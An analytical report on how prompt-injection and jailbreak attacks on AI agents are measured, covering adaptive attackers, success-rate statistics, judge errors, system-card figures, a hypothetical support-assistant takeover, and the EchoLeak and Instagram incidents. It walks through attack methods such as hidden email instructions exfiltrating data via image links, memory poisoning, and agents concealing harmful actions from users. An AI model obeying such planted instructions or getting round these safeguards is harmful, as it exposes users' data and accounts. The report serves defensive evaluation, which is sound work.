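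Test results also depend heavily on which model plays the attacker. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 17, so a developer who tested with GPT-5.4 alone would have seen about a third as many failures as with Opus alone. All three attackers together found about twice as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, but in three times as many battles. *AutoPI* (2026) similarly argues that testing with even an adaptive attacker will overstate a system's security if the attacker only rewords one kind of trick.

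Jain and colleagues also saved the messages from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The messages worked again in 67 per cent of trials on the same model, but in only 12 per cent on the other two models. A static set of attacks collected from one model can therefore make a different model look safe, even though an attacker working directly on that model would find other attacks that work.

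These tests may understate the real danger, because models refuse to write some attacks that a human would write, and most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five battles. They may also overstate it, because the defenders could not remember earlier rounds. When defenders were given that memory, the attackers' success rate in three of the scenarios fell from 57 to 31 per cent. A company that connects repeated attempts by the same user would presumably benefit similarly.

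### Limits outside the model

All twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* depend on a model or a filter recognising an attack, or on a model ignoring it. Another approach is to have ordinary software decide what the agent may do, regardless of how an attack has affected the model. Researchers call this an out-of-band defence, because it works outside the stream of text that the attacker can influence.

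*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups that were supposed to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This method suits secrets because a program can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognise a fraudulent payment.

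More ambitious designs control the agent's actions. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second reads untrusted material but can't change the plan. Progent checks every tool call against a set of rules. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because attacks on an already fixed plan are bound to fail in most of the scenarios they used. The explanation is reasonable, but five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, so an independent test would be valuable.

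Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that confidence in these designs rests on the same kind of static benchmark that made the earlier defences look strong. Their summary overstates the problem when it says that every design has faced only static tests. As they later acknowledge, Progent's designers tried adaptive attacks and reported success rates between about 0.5 and 4.2 per cent. But nobody has yet attacked the whole group of designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the other twelve defences.

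Narisetty and colleagues ran an initial test of Progent, using a small open model as the agent. A standard fixed attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. They then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, a language model that writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The attack presented the malicious action as already approved. It succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, less often than the fixed attack, perhaps because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The adaptive attack was therefore a weak test of Progent, as they acknowledge. They also disclose that their company sells security tools built on this approach and that the work has not been peer-reviewed.

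Other results are mixed. Ma and colleagues found that five defences kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on GPT-4o mini, but their adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent. *INFUSE* (2026) found that neither Progent nor a design modelled on CaMeL clearly reduced the attack success rate, and that Progent cut the agent's useful work by about two-thirds or more on three of four models. However, *INFUSE* adapted both designs to a different kind of agent, and it cautions against applying the result to other versions. Even if a defence is sound in principle, a company therefore still needs to test its own installation.

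These designs also need a rule for which text to trust. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes two agents that each use CaMeL, one working with a database and the other with email. An attacker hides an instruction in the database, the first agent passes it on, and the second agent's planning model treats it as a legitimate message. Even a single agent has to let untrusted text affect its actions to carry out some ordinary requests, such as reading an email and adding any meeting it mentions to the calendar. The software can ask the user to approve each such action, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

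### How real attackers behave

If real attackers mostly copy old tricks, a static test may be a fair imitation of them. The best evidence that they do comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 cases. 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of these cases, so a short static list would cover nearly all of them.

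Most of these instructions weren't attempts to steal from anyone. The sites' own operators had planted about 80 per cent of those in the main collection, often to confuse or detect the programs that copy their pages. The most common template asks the model to return random numbers. When the researchers tried the instructions on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, for smaller models reading plain text.

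However, the search could find only crude attacks. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, so they would have missed an instruction disguised as a routine step in the user's task. They also searched only public pages and server responses, which excludes attacks emailed to particular victims. Their results show that crude injections are common and mostly fail, but they don't establish that sophisticated ones are rare.

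The fullest account of people who misuse a model directly is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of these users had Claude help them write malware. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had broken into, which is a sign of a more serious operation. The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

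A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. The most dangerous group ran an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk users did. It stood out because it had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out much of the operation on its own.

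This weakens the argument that most attackers are too unskilled to adapt. The attacker that Ma and colleagues built needs little more than access to a good language model, which invents new attacks in every round. Someone who couldn't invent a new prompt injection could still run a program that does. However, Guru and colleagues don't report anyone in their data running such a program. They describe what people used Claude for, not how they got past its safeguards. They could also study only users Anthropic had caught, who are probably less careful than the rest.

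Neither study records what attackers do after a refusal, which is what distinguishes adaptive attackers from static ones. Developers that monitor accounts could count how often banned users reworded a blocked request and how many tries they needed. Until someone publishes such figures, a developer protecting anything valuable should assume that attackers adapt. A developer that is wrong about this will have spent too much on testing and perhaps added safeguards that make the product less useful, as PIGuard did, but one that wrongly assumes attackers don't adapt will learn about successful attacks from its customers.

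## What an attack success rate shows

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system being tested. It also depends on how many times the attacker tries, what the testers count as an attempt, and how they decide that an attack has worked. Two honest testers can therefore publish very different rates for the same agent.

### One agent, four rates

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports four attack success rates for one agent. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are out of date, but the reasons they differ still apply.

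CAISI used AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Nasr and colleagues later ran their search program. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI staff and UK AISI testers then wrote attacks for this particular model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others so that tricks suited only to the first set wouldn't inflate the result. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings that the team hadn't used in development.

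CAISI also looked separately at five things an attacker might want. The mildest was to have the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to have it email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, worked more often than average. The theft of files worked less often, though one success would do serious damage. A tester could lower the average without making the agent any safer by adding a few more tasks as hard as the theft.

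Finally, CAISI ran each of these attacks 25 times, and the average rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

### What repetition does to a rate

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the result of one try doesn't affect the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

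Even a low success rate can pose a high risk if an attacker can try many times. If each planted email has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, and one who sends 500 has about a 92 per cent chance.

CAISI's figures don't fit this formula. At 57 per cent per try, at least one of five tries should succeed 98.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of failing 25 times in a row should be less than one in a billion. CAISI observed 80 per cent success after 25 tries, so the attacks presumably failed every time in about a fifth of cases. If an attack always works on one task and never works on another, the average success rate is 50 per cent after one try and after 25. Putting an average into the formula therefore overestimates the success of repeated tries whenever some targets are easier than others.

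Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results from February 2026 for attacks on the model while it used a computer through its graphical interface. Attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and in 78.6 per cent of cases by the 200th. The formula predicts 98 per cent after only 20 attempts. Even so, anyone who saw only the first-attempt figure would have underestimated a persistent attacker's success rate by a factor of more than four.

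The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because it assumes that p stays the same. An attacker who learns from each refusal improves, as Jain and colleagues' attackers with memory did. A tester who wants to know what 200 tries would achieve should run 200 tries with an attacker who can learn, rather than calculate the answer from the success rate of one try.

### When every attack fails

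Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 failed attacks, for example, a tester can say that the success rate is probably below 1 per cent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on this bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983, to answer critics who consider static benchmarks almost worthless. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful replies to 1 per cent of prompts or to half that many. If 520 prompts, the number in the popular AdvBench set, produce no harmful replies, the tester should be about 93 per cent confident in the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead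 one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result should make the tester only about 56 per cent confident in the lower one. Static tests are therefore good at ruling out common failures but poor at ruling out rare ones, even those that would be catastrophic.

Skilled attackers can get round this limit. Kaur imagines a red team that would break an insecure system 90 per cent of the time and a secure one 10 per cent of the time. One failed attempt by this team is as much evidence of security as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts when the harm is as rare as one in 1,000. If the team would break both systems 90 per cent of the time, its failure would not help show which system it faced, even though its success rate against insecure systems is the same. These numbers are illustrative. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

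The bound of 3/n holds only if the attempts are roughly independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one attempt than to 300. Kaur adds that if a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, all its replies may reflect a single decision. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models say more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspect they are being evaluated.

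The bound also applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. No amount of repeating the older attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have revealed that new ones could succeed 81 per cent of the time.

### Two contests, and the headlines they support

The largest sets of attempts come from public contests. Zou, Lin and colleagues, in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, describe a 2025 contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3.3 per cent, succeeded. They then put the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

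*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks. To succeed, contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action and give the user a final reply that concealed it. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages.

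Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. They hijacked every model at least once, with rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models look quite different depending on what one counts:

| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a concealed harmful action | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that produced a harmful action, concealed or not | about 2% | about 16% |
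| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| Successes when researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini is 17 times as vulnerable as Opus on the first count, but less than three times as vulnerable on the third. Requiring attacks to stay concealed reduced the success rate against Opus more than the rate against Gemini, because Opus's final reply more often revealed the attack.

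Gray Swan, which hosted the contest and sells protection against such attacks, announced the results under the line "No model was immune" in Dziemian (2026), *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Anthropic could have announced, just as truthfully, that 99.5 per cent of attempts on its best model failed. Gray Swan's claim means only that each model failed at least once, which was always likely with thousands of attempts on each. The 99.5 per cent figure depends on how good the attempts were, and most contestants' attempts weren't very good. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is fairer than either claim, because it reports both that every model failed and that the models differed sharply. Someone choosing between two models needs to know how they differed, while someone deciding whether to let an agent make payments without further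 checks needs to know that every model failed.

The 0.5 per cent success rate applies to deliberate attacks, so the risk depends on how many attacks an agent receives, which the contest didn't measure. Dziemian argues that the rate is serious because an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day, but most of those messages aren't attacks.

One also can't simply put the 0.5 per cent into the formula for repeated tries. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 average about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance, we would expect contestants to have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others, as in CAISI's test.

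### What contestants' choices do to the numbers

Contestants decide whether to enter, what to attack and when to give up, which affects the rate. Models look safer when a beginner enters for fun and fails 200 times, and weaker when a contestant finds a trick that works and reuses it wherever it might win a prize. In the 2026 contest, one person wrote a message that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers removed exact duplicates but still counted reworded copies.

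Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. These are good reasons to expect lower rates from the same people in real conditions. But Dziemian and colleagues also acknowledge that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence, and an average over all 464 contestants isn't an upper bound on what the best of them could do.

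The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Contestants saw the models under false names, in a different order for each person, so they couldn't pick out the one with the worst reputation. Most models also had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

The success rate also depends on what the organisers count as an attempt. In the 2026 contest, people could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts. Dividing by submitted attempts would have given an overall rate of 12.8 per cent, four times as high. The gap was much larger in an earlier contest, because contestants submitted the prompts they had already seen work. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that 83.2 per cent of submitted prompts succeeded, but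 only 7.7 per cent of those tried in a practice area.

### When two rates can be compared

The overall rates in the 2025 and 2026 contests, 3.3 and 3.2 per cent, do not show whether agents became safer in between, because the models, scenarios and contestants all changed and the later contest counted only concealed hijacks.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. They argue that ignoring the first condition is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

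They find this mistake in well-known research. One team reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded 89 per cent of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. But the new method had 392 tries at each forbidden request, while the established one had only one. A request that gets through 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries.

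Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeating a request works without any jailbreak. They put 160 forbidden requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which used the same requests and about as many tries, the best method reached 88 per cent on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but much of the best method's success may have come from repeated tries rather than from the jailbreak itself.

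Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did. A model that answers such requests will have a high attack success rate, even though its answers may be harmless.

This argument applies to attack success rates, not to red teaming in general. One working attack proves that a flaw exists, however the tester found it, and a developer can fix the flaw without knowing how often the attack succeeds. Comparisons within one contest are also more reliable, because the models faced the same scenarios under the same rules.

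### Errors by automated judges

Large tests need a program, called a judge, to determine which attacks worked, and different judges give different results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges from published research on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under one kind of attack. The success rate for a model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge. A human reviewer put it at 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other.

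Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was safer. One made the newer model seem safer because it often missed replies that supplied fake news or fake reviews, most of which came from that model. The other, OpenAI's moderation filter, checked each reply without the request. It made the newer model seem more dangerous by flagging many of its refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

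All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them obvious failures. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human reviewer counted as successes. Even a single judge can produce different rates. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only the top score gave 1.3 per cent.

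The human figures are also open to dispute, because they came from a single reviewer, who was one of the researchers. The choice of judge matters less when an attack nearly always works. All eight judges scored a second, much stronger attack well above the first.

The effect of such errors can be calculated. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the tester will measure, on average, is:

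**t × a + f × (1 − a)**

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. A judge that is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each system can still produce measured rates of 46 and 60 per cent. This happens, for instance, if the judge recognises 76 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the failures on the first system, but recognises 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the failures on the second. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each system, which researchers rarely do.

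False positives matter most when real successes are rare. FAR.AI's judges missed 24 per cent of successes and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of failures. If equally accurate judges scored a system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, they would report about 2.4 per cent, and about five in six of the reported successes would be mistakes. Tests of agents can partly avoid this problem, because ordinary code can check whether the agent sent the email or ran the script. Dziemian and colleagues used such checks for the harmful action in most scenarios, and used a language model to judge whether the final reply concealed that action.

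### False alarms

A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero. To judge a defence, a reader also needs its false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Researchers seldom measure how much a defence hinders its users. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only three assessed utility.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. Suppose an office assistant reads 10,000 messages, one of which contains an attack, and its filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. The office will get about 100 false alarms for one real attack.

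Anthropic gives some information about false alarms in its filters for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the filters on Fable deliberately err on the side of caution and still block some harmless requests. In November, Anthropic released the next version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the new Fable blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. That is probably good for users, but it doesn't show how often the filters block harmless requests. The share of requests blocked could have fallen from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent or from 0.2 per cent to 0.09 per cent, and some of those requests may have been harmful.

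### Prompt injection in system cards

VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.6 system card presents Anthropic as the only developer that publishes detailed figures on prompt injection. The table combines some of these figures with results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported those results.

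| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
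| Opus 5 | Browser, no extra safeguards | 3.7% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, with safeguards | 0% |

Anthropic separates the results by setting, so customers can look up the one closest to their own. A company that uses Opus 4.6 only for coding faces very different risks from one that lets it operate a desktop. The ranking of models can also depend on the setting. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 5.9 per cent after 15 attempts, but better in the browser without extra safeguards, with a rate of 0.93 per cent.

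Anthropic's system cards from September 2026 open with comparisons between its own models. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", a simpler and slightly stronger claim than the card's.

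Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra count the model as failing if any of several attempts succeeds. This produces a higher failure rate than counting each attempt separately, so comparing it with another model's per-attempt rate would make OpenAI's model look weaker than it is. For prompt injection, Anthropic published a comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 20.0 per cent after 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Opus 5. The comparison is more credible because the attacks came from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the 2026 contest, but Dziemian and colleagues later replayed the collected attacks on it. The attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is strong evidence of improvement against those attacks, though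 not against new ones written for Gemini 3 Pro. The 16 per cent rate can't be compared with the 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the attacks and the number of attempts differed.

Opus 5's attack success rate of zero in the browser, which led The Decoder to suggest that the problem might be solved, comes from a test of 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound is 3/129, or 2.3 per cent, and at that rate an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 30 tries. The rate of 3.7 per cent without safeguards doesn't match a whole number of scenarios out of 129, so it probably counts individual attempts. In that case there may have been more trials, and the bound would be lower. The zero also applies only with Auto Mode switched on, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and checks risky actions before the agent takes them. A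 customer who connects the same model to a browser with other software doesn't get that protection.

Before relying on the zero success rate, a customer would want to know whether the attackers understood both layers and could revise their attacks after each failure, and how often Auto Mode stops an action the user wanted. A zero success rate over 129 scenarios is impressive if the attackers were strong and the false alarms few, but if the attacks were written before Auto Mode existed, it mainly shows that Auto Mode stops old attacks.

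## Whether tests cover the product as it is used

A company that builds its own assistant on Claude Opus 5 gets the model that Anthropic tested, but not necessarily Auto Mode or Anthropic's other software. The company adds its own tools, connects its own records and decides what the assistant may do with them. Each of these steps can create a security hole, so Sinha and colleagues, among others, want testers to attack whole systems.

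### An assistant that can change account details

Suppose a phone company puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant can look up a customer, read the notes on her account, change her email address and send a password reset link. The company has chosen a model with excellent scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A thief opens a chat, gives the username of a customer called Ruth and asks the assistant to change her email address to his. The assistant passes the request to the program that edits accounts. Neither checks who is asking, because the developers of each assumed the other would. The thief then asks for a password reset link and receives it. A jailbreak test wouldn't have caught this, because changing an address is part of the assistant's job and the model had no reason to refuse. An ordinary software test would have caught it, because the tester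 would ask to change another customer's address and then check the database to see whether it changed.

The company now makes customers log in first, so the thief logs in to his own account and asks for a change to Ruth's. If the assistant works through a single staff account that can edit every customer's record, Ruth is protected only if the model refuses. A tester could find this flaw by logging in as one customer and trying to change another's details, or by reading the list of the assistant's permissions. The company can fix it by limiting the assistant to the logged-in customer's account.

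But the assistant also reads text written by strangers. The thief fills in the company's public form for reporting nuisance calls, gives Ruth's number and includes an instruction to change her email address. The company files his report with the notes on her account. When Ruth logs in a week later to ask about her bill, the assistant reads the notes and may obey the instruction. The new limit doesn't help because the assistant now has Ruth's permissions. A test for indirect prompt injection would catch this only if the testers knew that the form fed into the notes. They would need a list of everything the assistant reads and who can write to each source.

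If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the thief can spread the attack over several of them. His report might only say that Ruth has confirmed a new address by phone, which the assistant saves as a fact. When she asks a month later whether her details are up to date, the assistant replaces her correct address with the false one. Neither conversation looks like an attack, and a tester who clears the memory before every attempt will miss it.

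Finally, the company adds a password recovery service. Its users can't log in, so the service skips the login check, and the thief's first attack works again. To catch this, testers have to repeat old attacks through every route into the product whenever the company changes it. A better model would have made the planted text less likely to work, but the identity check would still have been missing.

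### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May. Aim Labs published it in June under the name EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

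*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account of the attack from Aim Labs, which found the vulnerability. Copilot answers an employee's question by searching for relevant material and passing it to the model. Aim Labs therefore wrote an email that would seem relevant to many common office topics. The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

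Microsoft had safeguards against most of these steps, and Aim Labs got past all of them:

- A filter looked for prompt injections, but the email read as though its instructions were meant for the employee, and it never mentioned AI.
- Another safeguard removed links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- A browser policy allowed images only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch content from elsewhere.
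- Copilot normally shows which documents it has used, but the email told it not to mention this one.

Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, likewise describe the attack as a chain of bypasses. Each of the bypassed safeguards could have done well in a separate test. To find the flaw, Aim Labs had to follow a single message from the inbox to the attacker's server, which took several attempts. The first version of the attack worked only if the employee clicked a link, and a later one only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The researchers removed that requirement after searching the approved addresses for a more useful address.

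Ravia describes the safeguards but not what testing Microsoft had done. Microsoft's red team had attacked many of the company's AI products by then, so it may have tested Copilot too. The team had good reason to try this kind of attack, which Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He warns about any system that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send data out. Copilot could do all three, so a tester could have decided to try stealing private data through it without knowing the tricks that Aim Labs used.

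Ravia puts more emphasis on the attack's novelty. He uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source gets a model to use trusted data, and argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence. His example is the stack overflow, one kind of buffer overflow, which engineers learned to block with a specific safeguard once they had distinguished it from the other kinds. This is a reasonable hope, although his company sells a guardrail for the problem he named. Willison's point matters more for judging Microsoft's testing, because testers can look for a familiar kind of attack even if the exact route is new.

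Neither Aim Labs nor Microsoft knew of any victims. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack before then. A bank that tested its own copy of Copilot might have found EchoLeak, but it would have had to stop using the product or wait for Microsoft to fix it.

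### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the wider launch of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords. It had begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't log in. According to GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, hackers found a flaw in the assistant that same month.

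Hackers took over accounts by making a simple request to Meta's AI assistant. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which someone asks the assistant to link another person's account to a new email address. The hackers could then reset the password and log in. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that over the last weekend of May, they put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account and the account of a senior US Space Force official.

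Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. This explanation is plausible, since the model was asked to help someone regain an account and did so, much like the phone company's assistant in the first attack on Ruth. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection. He blames Meta for giving a chatbot the power to carry out the whole recovery process.

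A tester could have found the bug by asking for a reset with an address that wasn't on file. Meta's public documents don't show whether anyone tried. In its March announcement, Meta promises rigorous testing in a passage about AI that finds banned content. The announcement describes no security test of account recovery, and the breach letter doesn't mention one. Meta also praises a system that had stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. The letter doesn't explain why that system failed to stop thousands of similar takeovers.

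Meta was also slow to notice the attacks. They began around 17 April, according to the filing in Maine described in This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, and Meta dates its discovery to 31 May, the day instructions began spreading on the messaging service Telegram. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human, which would have kept Meta from receiving their reports, one of the simplest warnings of an attack.

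Meta notified at least 20,225 people. It describes its count of possible victims as an upper bound, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that, according to internal documents seen by the New York Times, about 34,000 accounts were affected and attackers had compromised roughly 20,000 of them. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, kept the attackers out even after they had reset a password, because it didn't depend on the support tool's decision.

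Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. It then made users of the affected accounts prove their identity, and promised to repair the address check before bringing the tool back. A spokesman said on the Monday that the problem was fixed, but on the Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. It is unclear from the reports whether these users lost their accounts in new attacks or had only just noticed old ones.

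The word "disabled" in Meta's letter to the attorneys general covers less than a reader might think. The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) quotes internal documents in which Meta agreed to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords, and to leave everything else running. Leaving the rest running was defensible if only this recovery route lacked the check, but Meta had not yet established that, because it was still reviewing similar recovery tools when it wrote the letter.

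### What incidents can show

*Ready. Fire!! Aim* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a consultant at the security firm IOActive, presents both cases as examples of "skipped fundamentals". That is fair to Meta, whose tool lacked a check that any account recovery system needs. It is too harsh on Microsoft, which had several safeguards in place that Aim Labs had to work to get round. But both companies gave an assistant more access than its task needed, and Lee's advice to limit that access would have reduced the damage in each case.

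Neither incident shows how good the company's testing was overall. Suppose one company finds and fixes 200 flaws before launch and misses one, while another finds none and also misses one. If attackers find both missed flaws, the public sees one incident at each company. Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Aim Labs's business is finding and publicising flaws, and the Instagram hackers defaced famous accounts. A thief who quietly copied a company's files through its assistant might never appear in the news.

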